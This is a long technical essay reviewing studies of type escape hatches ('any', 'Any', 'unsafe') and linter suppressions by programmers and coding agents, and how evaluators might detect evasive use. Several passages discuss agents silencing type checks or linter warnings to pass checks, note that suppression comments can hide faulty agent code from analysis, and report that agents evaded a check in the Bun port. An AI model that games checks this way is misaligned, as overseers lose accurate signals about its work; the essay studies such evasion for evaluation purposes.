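**Untyped libraries and limits of the language.** According to the documentation for typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* rule, `any` is acceptable for packages that have no type definitions yet and for code too complex for the type system to describe. Programmers also use `any` where a safer type exists. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) examined the 100 most-starred TypeScript repositories for types that extract a function's parameters or result. When such a type had to work for functions in general, programmers almost always described the function as `(...args: any[]) => any`. In the chat application Rocket.Chat, only 3 of 40 declarations used a sound alternative such as `(...args: never[]) => unknown`, which typescript-eslint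 recommends. An evaluator who treats every `any` as suspicious would flag this common idiom twice each time it appears.

TypeScript's *Any* describes JSON parsing as a good case for `any`, because the shape of data from a file or server is known only at run time. The type `unknown` also covers this case, and it requires programmers to check a value before using it. Replacing `any` with a precise type doesn't add a run-time check, and may discourage programmers from writing one. Troppmann, Fass and Staicu (2024), in *Typed and Confused*, analysed 30,000 open-source repositories and found signs that programmers write fewer run-time checks for parameters annotated with simple types such as `string`. In a few projects they showed that attackers could send values that violated the declared types.

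Programmers sometimes use `any` out of haste. TypeScript's older handbook page, *Basic Types*, allows it where a proper declaration "would take an inappropriate amount of effort". The current handbook suggests it for programmers who don't want to write out a long type just to get a line accepted. Of the reasons for using `any`, haste is the closest to evasion, although the line may well be correct. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) also cites a study by Hoeflich and colleagues, which found that developers sometimes prefer unsound type declarations.

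Of these reasons, only the function idiom has been counted. The others are plausible, but how often each applies in TypeScript is unknown.

### What Python studies add

Python has optional type annotations and its own `Any`, which works much like TypeScript's. Researchers have begun to sort individual uses of Python's `Any` by apparent purpose. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) reports 28,478 occurrences of `Any` in 221 GitHub projects that use the type checker mypy. One author read more than 5,000 annotations in ten large projects, and the other sampled 92 more from 30 projects. They identified eight patterns and wrote scripts to count some of them.

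The largest count was for dictionaries whose values have different types:

```python
def discount(item: dict[str, Any]) -> float:
    return item["price"] * 0.15
```

The item's price is a number and its name is text, but an ordinary dictionary type allows only one type for all the values. Nsofor and Greenman found 6,831 function signatures that used `Any` for dictionary values. Another 906 functions were wrappers, which take a function and return a modified version of it. Wrappers are hard to describe precisely in mypy. These counts suggest that a good deal of `Any` comes from the limits of the type system, but they don't show that programmers had no alternative. Python's `TypedDict`, for instance, can describe a dictionary like `item` if its keys are known in advance.

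Other uses were clearly avoidable. Some methods that return their own object had `Any` as the return type, although mypy has supported the precise type, `Self`, since version 1.0. Nsofor and Greenman could not tell whether the programmers didn't know about `Self` or had written the code before it was available. In the project wandb, a function that always raises an error had the return type `Any` instead of `Never`. Callers learn less from this signature, although it hides no fault in the function itself.

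Counts of `Any` in Python also depend on the type checker, because checkers treat missing type hints differently. Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon (2026), in *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks*, studied 152 popular libraries and frameworks, and the median one had hints on only 13.6% of its parameters, return values and variables. By default, mypy gives the unannotated places type `Any`, whereas Pyright could infer a type for 92.7% of them.

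Magalhães and colleagues also followed type hints through each project's history and found that 86.6% never changed once added. That figure covers all type hints, but if it also holds for `Any`, most uses that people meant to be temporary are still there.

Nsofor and Greenman caution that a repository can't show the trial and error that led to the published code. A programmer may have tried three precise types before giving up, or may have written `Any` straight away. Nsofor and Greenman propose studying this process through interviews, surveys and automatic reports from programming tools.

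### A poorer baseline than Rust's

An evaluator can learn more from an unsafe block than from an `any`. The operations in the block show part of its purpose, and by convention a SAFETY comment gives the reason. The braces show where the block starts and ends. A reviewer may have to read code outside them, but Rust's privacy rules can limit how much. In the `Stack` example, only code in the same module can change `len` directly.

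An `any` looks the same whether the author was migrating old code, working around an untyped library or hiding an error. TypeScript programmers have no custom of explaining it as settled as the one Rust programmers have for `unsafe`. typescript-eslint recommends explaining why the rule against `any` is silenced, but this doesn't apply in projects that never turned the rule on. An `any` also isn't enclosed in braces like an `unsafe` block, so the code doesn't mark where its effect on type checking ends.

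Five typescript-eslint rules can partly reconstruct the missing boundary around `any`. They report where code passes an `any` value to a function, assigns it, calls it, reads a property from it or returns it. A researcher could use them to measure how far each `any` spreads through the code. Neither Bogner and Merkel nor Lee and colleagues report such counts, so there is no human figure to compare an agent's code with.

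An evaluator can test a single `any` by replacing it with `unknown` and recompiling the project. If no new errors appear, the `any` was not hiding a type error in the current code. In the settings example, the compiler would report the line that reads `settings.port`, where the missing check belongs. It would report that line even if the settings file spelled "port" correctly.

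## How people suppress static analysis warnings

Unlike an `any`, which can silence errors wherever its value is used, a suppression affects only the code it covers. The Python linter Pylint can list the warnings each suppression hides. Hu and colleagues used such a list to check whether the suppressions in popular Python projects still hid any warnings.

### How many there are

Hu and colleagues began with 281 highly starred Python projects and kept the 46 that showed clear signs of using Pylint. These contain 7,357 suppressions in about 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines.

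Projects differ widely from that average. Fourteen have no suppressions, including the chatbot toolkit rasa, which has more than 116,000 lines of code. The server management tool salt has 3,200 suppressions, 43% of the total, and the image service thumbor has 255 in under 19,000 lines.

A project without suppressions is not necessarily stricter, because its developers may have switched a rule off for the whole project in a configuration file, which Hu and colleagues did not count. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the settings of 3,094 popular projects. Of the 651 that configured Pylint, 76% used its option for disabling rules. More than a third turned off the rule against classes with too few public methods, and about as many turned off the rule that reports leftover "fix me" notes.

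Hu and colleagues found that 35.5% of the suppressions they counted silence warnings about naming and other style conventions, and 18.4% silence warnings about code that catches too broad a class of errors. Warnings about bugs and run-time errors make up 10.4%, and security warnings 0.5%. Suppressing a warning about a variable name rarely leaves anything in the code that could cause a crash, so the number of suppressions alone is a poor measure of risk.

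### Matching suppressions with warnings

Hu and colleagues had Pylint print every warning it suppressed, with the line of the comment responsible, and built a map from the output instead of working out for themselves how much code each comment covers. Pylint's documentation page *suppressed-message / I0020* describes a message of this kind, which is off by default. A suppression is useless if the map links it to no warning.

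For ten of the projects, they also traced suppressions through the version history. They compared each commit, a saved version of the code, with the one before it and recorded every suppression that had disappeared, then added those still present in the newest commit they studied. They used the version control system Git, which can show the history of a single line, to trace each suppression comment back to the commit that introduced it, even if it had moved within the file. This gave 2,146 histories, from at most 1,000 commits per project. They checked 20 randomly chosen histories by hand and found no errors.

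The number of suppressions in a project tends to grow. It sometimes jumps when developers work through a backlog of warnings, fixing some and suppressing the rest. The dvc project gained 55 suppressions in one commit this way. Sharp drops often happen for reasons other than fixing the code. The dgl project, for example, went from 530 suppressions to 230 because its developers deleted 199 files.

People usually remove a suppression within months or leave it for years. In August 2023, the code formatter yapf still had suppressions from April 2015. Hu and colleagues read 23 commits that removed suppressions. Nine did so as a by-product of a larger change, and eight removed suppressions that had already become useless. Only five came after developers had fixed the underlying problem.

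### Suppressions that hide nothing

In the newest commits of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in the data-pipeline tool kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. Without yapf, the overall share would be 47%.

A suppression can become useless when the code or the linter changes. In one example, a class called `code_reader` broke Python's naming convention, and a comment silenced the warning. Somebody later renamed the class `CodeReader` but left the comment. The Pylint project warns that old suppressions pile up as its developers remove false positives. They also renamed the rule `broad-except`, and 99 of the useless suppressions still used the old name.

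Some of the 952 suppressions may hide nothing in one setup but still be needed in another. A developer told Hu and colleagues that certain warnings can't be solved for all versions of Python at once. For the type checker mypy, *Error codes for optional checks* gives an example of a comment that is needed under Python 3.8 but not under 3.9.

Hu and colleagues measured the 50.8% figure for one general-purpose linter in ten projects. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of false positives from security scanners, cites it as if it applied to those scanners.

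The share of human suppressions that are useless is also a poor baseline for judging new ones. A suppression normally hides a warning when someone adds it and becomes useless later, if at all. If nearly all of a coding agent's new suppressions hid a warning, that would not make them more suspicious than human ones, half of which have become useless over time.

### Suppressions that hide too much

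A suppression can also hide later warnings that nobody has seen. In one test file, a comment on line 15 turned off Pylint's warning about access to private members of other objects. At first it hid three warnings, all about the same function. Later edits introduced 56 more between lines 279 and 1680, about a different attribute, and the comment hid those too.

Hu and colleagues found 59 such cases by looking for suppressions that hid more warnings after a commit than before it. They call these "potentially unintended" because they could not tell whether the developers knew about the additional hidden warnings. Tests often examine private parts of the code they test, so the developers of that file might well have dismissed the 56 new warnings anyway. But in 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the suppression and a different person later made the edit that introduced the extra warnings. The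 two commits were 231 days apart on average.

Six of the 59 suppressions were useless at first and only later began to hide a warning. One was a comment in a web server class, for Pylint's warning about a method whose parameters differ from those in the parent class. It hid nothing until a developer replaced the parent class with its Python 3 equivalent. Pylint then had cause to warn about the method, which had not changed, but the old comment hid the warning.

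File-level suppressions account for 34 of the 59 cases but only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions in the ten projects. Most human suppressions are narrow, and 1,027 of them cover a single line.

### Why people suppress warnings

Hu and colleagues' first search for explanations returned 2,925 commits, too many to read, and many of those they looked at gave no reason for adding or removing a suppression. They narrowed the search to commits with "lint" in the message and read 46, half adding suppressions and half removing them. Where nobody had written down a reason, they reproduced the warning and tried to infer one from the code. They also wrote to 35 developers, and 11 replied. Together these sources covered 206 warnings in Python code.

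Another 240 warnings come from Java and JavaScript projects by software engineering students. The students ran several linters for a course, had an incentive to fix every useful warning, and then justified each one they left unfixed. Hu and colleagues call these unfixed warnings "suppressed" for simplicity, although they are not suppression comments in the code.

Some of the student warnings have more than one reason, so the 446 warnings produce 459 entries:

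| Reason | All | Student projects | Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 158 (34.4%) | 95 (37.5%) | 63 (30.6%) |
| Developer decision | 123 (26.8%) | 23 (9.1%) | 100 (48.5%) |
| Poor configuration of the linter | 97 (21.1%) | 97 (38.3%) | 0 |
| Misleading warning message | 31 (6.8%) | 19 (7.5%) | 12 (5.8%) |
| Correct warning in third-party code | 28 (6.1%) | 19 (7.5%) | 9 (4.4%) |
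| Unknown | 22 (4.8%) | 0 | 22 (10.7%) |
| Total | 459 | 253 | 206 |

In the combined data, false positives are the most common reason. In the Python projects, the only ones with real suppressions, the most common reason is a developer decision (100 of 206 cases), meaning that the developers understood the warning and agreed with it but chose to keep the code as it was. Of these 100 cases, 73 were about coding conventions. For instance, one developer kept the function name `getvalue()` because an external library used the same name.

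Another 26 fall under "high effort, low importance", which makes up 7.4% of all entries and 12.6% of the Python ones. Hu and colleagues give the example of 21 methods without documentation, which the developers thought were already clear enough. That one decision may account for most of the 26.

Single causes also account for many of the warnings in the student data. All 97 configuration cases are in JavaScript. The students' platform flagged functions with a complexity score above 4, for example, although the literature suggests a limit of 10. Of the 53 false positives in JavaScript, 51 came from one parser that could not handle the keywords `async` and `await`. The percentages count the warnings with each reason, and a single bug or decision can produce dozens of warnings.

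Misleading messages are harder to count because a developer who misreads a warning may sincerely report it as a false positive. Torsten (2014) wrote on a Python mailing list, in *How to detect unused PyLint declarations*, that developers tend to "just paper over the warnings" when they understand the messages poorly.

### Correct warnings that people leave alone

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studied 1,425 Java projects that refer to FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, two tools that look for likely bugs. Developers can suppress their warnings with annotations in the code or with a filter file that lists exceptions. Only 168 projects had suppressions in a filter file and 91 had annotations, and about 83% had neither. Some of those teams may have fixed every warning, but others may have ignored them, which requires no suppression unless warnings make the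 build fail.

Two of the researchers read the code behind 368 filter entries and 340 annotations and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Technical debt (a correct warning that the developers ignored) | 27% | 34% |
| Wrong assumption by the tool | 40% | 34% |
| Test code | 7% | 16% |
| Outside the scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |

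False positives are far rarer here than in Hu and colleagues' data, and much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Liargkovas and colleagues classify a warning as a wrong assumption when the tool correctly finds a pattern that does no harm in that program, or when the suggested repair isn't worth the effort. For example, FindBugs warns about a class that defines its own equality test without a matching hash code, which is harmless if the program never hashes the objects. Hu and colleagues might have counted some of these cases as false positives and others as developer decisions.

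Both studies found that people often silence warnings they could have acted on. In 28% of the annotations that Liargkovas and colleagues read, the warning was correct and easy to fix. Only 6% suppressed a correct warning that would have taken major rework to fix. Annotations take little time to write, and some may have served as reminders.

None of this shows evasive use by itself, because neither study recorded whether fixing the warnings was part of the developers' task.

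### Type checkers, ESLint and security scanners

In Python, the comment `# type: ignore` silences mypy. Nsofor and Greenman searched their 221 projects for one form of it, which permits a method that does not fit its parent class:

```python
class Shop:
    def price(self, item: int | str) -> int:
        return 5

class Kiosk(Shop):
    def price(self, item: int) -> int:  # type: ignore[override]
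        return item + 1
```

The warning that this comment suppresses is correct. Code that treats a `Kiosk` as a `Shop` may pass an item's name instead of its number, and the addition then fails. Nsofor and Greenman found 652 such comments. They could locate the parent class for 146 of them, and in 118 of those the overriding method took different argument types from the parent's method. They have not yet confirmed that these 118 are unsafe in the way `Kiosk` is, and even an unsafe method causes an error only when it is called with the wrong type.

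Research on ESLint has focused on project settings. In *The Adoption of JavaScript Linters in Practice*, Tómasdóttir, Aniche and van Deursen (2020) analysed more than 9,500 configuration files, interviewed 15 developers and surveyed 337. The rules a project turns off in its settings do not show how often its developers suppress warnings on individual lines.

ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a way for teams to turn on a new rule in a codebase that already breaks it many times and postpone the fixes. One command silences all existing violations and lists them in a file, which ESLint recommends committing to the repository. The linter then reports only new violations. An agent asked to fix the existing violations would be evading the task if it ran the same command.

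Postponement can also spread by imitation. The company Zip put `# type: ignore` at the top of its legacy files so that it could start checking the rest with the type checker Pyright. According to Zip's *Alice Neel and static type checking*, many developers then copied the comment from those files without thinking. A coding agent that imitates nearby files could do the same without intending to avoid a check.

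*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) recommends that users of security scanners suppress and prioritize warnings so that they can concentrate on the most important weaknesses. In Liargkovas and colleagues' data, security warnings make up only 4% of the suppressions in filter files. They see this as a sign that developers take security warnings more seriously than others. But they did not count how many security warnings the tools had raised, so there may have been few to suppress.

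### Rules that make suppressions accountable

Several tools let a team set conditions for suppressions. One common condition is that the comment must name the warning it silences. The documentation for mypy shows why, with a line that assigns a number to a text attribute and also misspells the attribute's name:

```python
f.nme = 42  # type: ignore
```

The author expected an error about the number, but the bare `# type: ignore` comment also hides the misspelling. With `# type: ignore[assignment]`, mypy still reports the misspelled name.

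A team can also require a description in suppression comments. The typescript-eslint rule *ban-ts-comment* sets a minimum length for the description and lets a team prescribe its form. One example from typescript-eslint is a pattern that accepts only an error number followed by "because" and a reason. The TypeScript compiler does not compare that number with the error being suppressed, so the number is only for human readers.

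Other rules deal with suppressions that have outlived their purpose. `@ts-ignore` has no effect if the next line is free of errors, so nobody learns that it has become unnecessary. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) introduced `@ts-expect-error`, which silences an error in the same way but causes one itself if there is nothing to silence:

```ts
// @ts-expect-error
console.log(47 * "octopus");   // accepted: the comment hides a type error

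// @ts-expect-error
console.log(1 + 1);            // rejected: the comment is unused
```

The feature's immediate purpose was to support tests that may have to call a function with arguments of the wrong type to see whether it rejects them at runtime. Josh Goldberg, who implemented the feature, compares it to an ESLint option that reports unused suppressions. He describes `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where TypeScript's errors are wrong.

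Microsoft still recommended `@ts-ignore` over `@ts-expect-error` during an upgrade, when a line fails under one version of TypeScript and not another, and for large projects where new errors appear in code with no clear owner. The stricter *noTsIgnore* rule in Biome, another linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, warns about every `@ts-ignore` by default and can automatically replace it with `@ts-expect-error`. The new comment makes it easier to notice when the error has gone, but nobody has to look at the error to make the replacement.

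Most Python projects do not enable the options that check suppression comments. Pylint and mypy can both report useless suppressions, although Hu and colleagues knew of no analyser except Pylint that could. Yang and colleagues found mypy's option enabled in 35.6% of the 1,086 projects that configured mypy. Only 4.8% required suppression comments to name an error code. Among the projects that configured Pylint, 3.2% enabled its report of useless suppressions, and that report cannot fail a run unless the team changes another setting.

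These rules make suppressions easier to review and clean up, but they do not detect faults. The name-badge function crashes when a guest has no last name, and its author could silence the compiler like this:

```ts
function badge(g: Guest) {
  // @ts-expect-error: every guest has a last name
  return g.last.toUpperCase();
}
```

The comment's description is longer than ten characters, so it satisfies even the strict settings of typescript-eslint. The compiler accepts the comment as long as the type allows the last name to be missing. It flags the comment only when somebody makes the last name required, and by then the line no longer has a type error.

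### What an evaluator can compare

An agent's new suppressions are best compared with the new suppressions that people add. Hu and colleagues read 23 commits in which people added suppressions, and 17 of them were part of work on new code. In 16 of those 17 cases, the suppressions were in a separate commit that the developers later merged together with the code. It is therefore ordinary for people to write code, get a linter warning and suppress it before the merge, and an agent that does the same is not yet doing anything unusual.

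The kind of warning suppressed matters more than the number of suppression comments. A single comment that hides a warning about a variable with no value deserves more attention than a hundred that hide warnings about long lines. An evaluator can see what a comment hides by having the linter list suppressed warnings, or by deleting the comment and running the linter again. An evaluator can also easily measure how much code each comment covers. Only about one in eighteen human suppressions covers a whole file, so an agent that regularly silences whole files departs from the human pattern, and its comments are more likely to hide warnings that nobody has read.

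An agent's failure to explain a suppression is weak evidence of evasion, because many human commits don't explain theirs either. The share is unclear. Hu and colleagues did not report one, and they selected commits that mention linting, which probably favored developers who explain themselves. Liargkovas and colleagues recorded each annotation's justification field but did not report how often developers had filled it in.

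The studies also provide little evidence of how often people wrongly dismiss warnings. The closest evidence comes from the student projects, because the students' task was to fix the warnings. They left 274 in their final code, and Hu and colleagues excluded 34 of these (12%) from the breakdown of reasons because the students had left them by mistake.

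## Type escape hatches in pull requests written by agents

Lee and colleagues compared TypeScript pull requests by coding agents with pull requests by people. They hypothesized that agents would use the type system to get past checks "instead of solving the actual problems in the codebases". They found that agents' pull requests added nine times as many uses of `any` on average, but that projects accepted them more often. Agents probably do add more uses of `any`, although the factor of nine is fragile. The finding about acceptance is probably wrong.

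### Choosing the pull requests

The requests come from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened on GitHub by August 1, 2025. The dataset also includes diffs, reviews and comments for 33,596 of these, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Any result from the dataset describes the agents of mid-2025.

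*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, explains how they identified the agents' pull requests. Codex, Copilot and Cursor leave their names in the branch name, Devin has its own GitHub account, and Claude Code adds a co-author line. For comparison, the team sampled 6,628 other pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. A pull request therefore counts as "human" if none of the five agents left a trace, even if a developer copied the code from a chatbot.

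To select pull requests that involved types, Lee and colleagues first used text patterns to find those that changed a TypeScript file and either had type-related syntax in the diff or mentioned types in the description. They then used one instance of the language model GPT-4o to classify whether each request was really about types, and a second instance to check the classification.

| Stage | Agent requests | Human requests |
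|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the pattern search | 1,083 | 655 |
| After the language model's review | 545 | 269 |

The paper labels the starting sets as TypeScript, but 33,596 is the number of pull requests in AIDev's whole curated subset, across all languages. This may be one reason the filter kept 1.6% of the agent pull requests and 5.3% of the human ones.

Two researchers labeled 50 pull requests by hand to test the filter. The pattern search found 85% of the type-related ones, and the language model's review made no mistakes. With only 50 pull requests, a model that is wrong 5% of the time would still make no mistakes in about one test out of thirteen.

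The prompt for GPT-4o gave examples of type-related work, such as fixing type errors and converting `any` to specific types. The 814 remaining pull requests made changes that dealt with types, so their averages don't apply to everyday TypeScript work by agents or people.

Another possible weakness is that some of the human diffs were incomplete, which would make the human count of `any` too low. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that AIDev did not include detailed commit data for human pull requests, so Pham and Ghaleb downloaded it from GitHub themselves. Lee and colleagues do not describe how they obtained the human diffs they used.

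### What "nine times" means

The factor of nine comes from averages of 2.16 new uses of `any` per agent pull request and 0.24 per human one. In total, the agents added about 1,180 uses and the people added about 65. With so few human uses, one unusual pull request could change the ratio greatly. If one person had added 100 more uses while importing old code, the human average would be 0.61 and the ratio would fall to three and a half.

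A single human-written file reversed the TypeScript comparison in *AIRA* (2026), an audit of risky patterns in AI-written and human-written files. The human files had 0.32 serious findings per file, against 0.15 for the AI-written ones, but 22 of the 32 human findings came from that one file. Without it, the human rate dropped to 0.10.

Lee and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). Their value is 0.32, which lets a reader work out the spread:

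(2.16 − 0.24) / 0.32 = 6.0

Because a request can't add fewer than zero uses of `any`, a spread of six around an average of about two means that some requests added far more than the rest, and at least one agent request must have added more than 20. The number of such requests can't be determined from the published figures. Perhaps 27 agent requests (5%) added 33 uses each and the others averaged about half a use. Those 27 would then account for three-quarters of all the additions, and an ordinary agent request would look much like a human one. The figures would also fit a sample in which one request added 165 and the others averaged 1.9. Counts of this kind are usually closer to the first pattern. The suppressions that Hu and colleagues counted were similarly concentrated, with one project far ahead of the rest.

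Cohen's d can also be converted to a probability. If both groups were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a randomly chosen agent request would add more `any` than a randomly chosen human one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is only a rough guide, because the data are far from normal. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.16 and a standard deviation of 6 would have 36% of agent requests adding a negative number of `any`, which is impossible.

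Ties are a further problem, because most of the human pull requests added no `any` and many of the agent requests probably added none either. If 30% of agent requests and 10% of human ones added at least one, then in 63% of random pairs of one agent and one human request, both would have added none. The agent's request would have added more in about 29% of pairs and the human's in about 8%.

The Mann-Whitney test, which Lee and colleagues also ran, suits such data better because it uses only the order of the values. Its p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the test covered all 814 requests, that p-value corresponds to a probability of roughly 58% to 61% that a randomly chosen agent request added more `any` than a randomly chosen human one, counting each tie as half. A handful of extreme requests could not produce this result alone, so agents in this sample tended to add more `any` than people,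 though the difference is modest for a typical pair of requests.

### Differences between agents

Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex added 2.34. Copilot removed more than it added. Devin added the most in total because it wrote more of the pull requests.

The kinds of tasks the agents were given may explain part of this. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts pull requests by task type in AIDev's curated subset. Copilot is the only one of the five agents with more bug fixes (1,993) than new features (1,661), whereas Codex has 4,338 fixes and 10,019 features. A fix often touches old code that already contains `any`, which the agent can then remove, while a new feature offers less to remove. The counts cover all programming languages, so they make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it for the 545 requests.

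Agents also used more non-null assertions and type assertions than people did. But they used more of every advanced type construct Lee and colleagues looked for, including the safe ones. The average agent request contained 5.5 to 6.7 different constructs, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people. An author who writes more typed code has more chances to use `any` or a non-null assertion. Dividing the number of escape hatches by the amount of typed code would show whether agents use them more readily, but the paper reports only counts per request.

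### Did projects accept agents' requests more often?

Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agent requests and 25.3% of the human ones, which they call surprising given the agents' heavier use of escape hatches. The paper also gives rejection rates, and these change the picture:

| Outcome | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
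| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of decided requests | 52% | 91% |

If "neither" means that the request was still waiting for a decision, people did far better than agents on decided requests, with about 68 of the 75 human ones succeeding. Counting only decided requests is an established approach. For example, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) kept only closed requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and found that 61% were merged (6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected).

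The 72.1% of type-related human pull requests listed as open is suspiciously high. Pham and Ghaleb also used AIDev's human requests, and 6,135 of their 6,618 (93%) were closed. Projects have no obvious reason to leave so many of the type-related ones open. Lee and colleagues' data may be missing outcomes, in which case the 91% covers only the requests that happened to have a recorded outcome.

The paper's statistics don't fit the full sample either. For the difference in acceptance, it reports a chi-squared value of 27.52 and a Cramér's V of 0.32. V is the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of requests, so these values imply about 269 requests, the size of the human group alone. With all 814 requests, V would be 0.18, a weaker association.

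Pham and Ghaleb's larger sample is more reliable. In it, projects merged 82.8% of closed pull requests written by people and 76.8% of those written by agents. Li and colleagues (2025) also found that projects accepted agents' requests less often than people's. Both results support the reversal, but the gap is probably much smaller than 52% against 91%.

Lee and colleagues infer from the acceptance rates that projects may be taking on hidden maintenance work from agents' type code. Testing this would require comparing how readily projects accept requests with many new `any` types and requests with none, which the paper doesn't do. Many other things also affect acceptance. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, used 64 features to model the outcomes of 40,214 AIDev requests and found that attributes of the submitter mattered most, for both agents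 and people.

### Other explanations for the difference

Pull request size does not explain the extra `any`, at least not in AIDev as a whole. Pham and Ghaleb found that the median agent request changed 90 lines and the median human one 88. But the median does not describe the largest requests, and a few of those may contain most of the additions. The type-related sample could also differ from the rest of the dataset.

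The kind of work does differ. New features made up 43% of the agent requests that Pham and Ghaleb studied and 28% of the human ones. Tests were the fourth most common task for agents but were not among the top four for people. Test code often contains deliberately incomplete objects:

```ts
const user = { id: 7 } as any;   // the test needs only the id
greet(user);
```

Extra test code can therefore raise an agent's count with harmless uses.

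The projects may differ too. AIDev's agent pull requests come from repositories with as few as 100 stars, while the human ones come from repositories with at least 500. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that repositories enter the dataset because somebody used an agent there, so they are not a random sample of GitHub. Comparing agents and people within the same project, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) does for violations of architectural rules, would remove some of these differences.

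Counting with text patterns introduces errors of its own. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns, which do not parse the code, can miss unusual syntax. Such patterns can also count too much. If an author wraps existing code in an `if` block, the code moves to the right and the diff shows it as new:

```diff
-const rows: any[] = load();
+  const rows: any[] = load();
```

A search of the added lines finds an `any` here, although the code has no more of them than before. Authors who restructure a lot of code would have high counts of both additions and removals.

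Lee and colleagues also left the agents' instructions out of the study. A user may have told an agent to get a prototype compiling quickly, or to follow a style guide that bans `any`. Without the instructions, nobody can tell legitimate use from evasive use.

The hypothesis that agents bypass checks instead of solving problems is still untested. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound types, but they measured how often certain words appear in diffs. An agent that imitates the loosely typed files around it would produce the same counts as one that adds `any` whenever the compiler reports an error. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking the agent's log to see whether the `any` appeared right after a compiler error, and whether that error pointed to a real fault.

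### Agents with known instructions

The instructions are public and somebody judged the suppressions in one small experiment, *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026). Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 added type annotations to two company-owned JavaScript codebases with 81,000 lines in total. They had to deal with 633 type errors without changing what the program does. After each edit, a script compared the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerted the agent to any difference. If fixing an error required a change in behavior, the agents were instructed to silence the error with `@ts-expect-error` and, if it was a bug, mark it for a person to review.

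Averaged over three runs, the agents cleared all 633 errors in about 20 minutes and left 409 suppressions. Pohle judged 383 of these necessary and 26 avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, the agent had silenced the same bug in several places where it appeared instead of once at its source.

That is about five suppressions per thousand lines. Almost all of them did what the task required, and even the avoidable ones look clumsy rather than evasive, so a simple count would look more alarming than it should.

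Other agents are designed to suppress some warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents a system in which one agent decides whether a static analysis warning is correct, and a second then fixes the code if it is or suppresses the warning if it is not. A suppression is legitimate if the first agent judged the warning correctly, but the number of suppressions does not show how often it did.

### What "Debt Behind the AI Boom" measures

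A much larger study covers more recent code but does not count escape hatches. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories in which Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had left a trace. The study ran ESLint, Pylint and the security scanner Semgrep on each changed file as it was before and after the commit. It counts a problem as introduced if it appears only after the commit and on a line the commit changed, and as fixed if it appears only before the commit.

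Liu and colleagues found that 9.1% of the commits introduced problems, 484,366 in total. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% correctness issues such as undefined variables, and 4.7% security issues. The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed. Of the introduced problems that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the newest version of the code. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real.

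Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison group because they considered a reliable one too difficult to construct. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace in the version history, and commits with a trace may include human edits. Their 9.1% may therefore be better or worse than the human figure. In a small comparison of 300 AI-written and 300 human-written files, *AIRA* found more faulty error handling in the AI-written code (61 cases against 43) but more faulty background tasks in the human code (28 against 15).

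The study also gives no figure for `any`. The rule `no-explicit-any` is not among the five most frequently reported for JavaScript and TypeScript, the fifth of which has 8,677 reports. Bogner and Merkel got nearly ten times that many reports from `no-explicit-any` in far fewer projects, so Liu and colleagues probably did not enable it.

Suppressions could even improve an agent's score in this kind of study. The most common problem that Liu and colleagues found was error handling that catches too much, with 41,374 cases. In one of their examples, Claude Code added Python code to the web archiving tool ArchiveBox that silently ignores every error while loading a file. A comment would hide such code from Pylint:

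```python
try:
    data = json.load(f)
except:  # pylint: disable=bare-except
    pass
```

By default, Pylint and ESLint don't report warnings suppressed by comments, and Liu and colleagues don't describe overriding this behavior. If an agent writes the code and the comment together, the warning never appears in the results. If it adds the comment to old code, the warning disappears between the two versions, and the analysis records a fix.

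## The Bun port and its 13,000 unsafe blocks

Lee and colleagues could not tell legitimate from evasive uses of `any` because they did not have the agents' instructions. Instructions are public for one very large body of agent-written code. In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig into Rust. A week after the merge, the code contained 13,365 uses of `unsafe`. Most of these came from the design of the Zig original and from Bun's C and C++ libraries rather than from evasion of Rust's compiler. The agents did evade a check during the port, but the clearest cases were edits that need no unsafe code.

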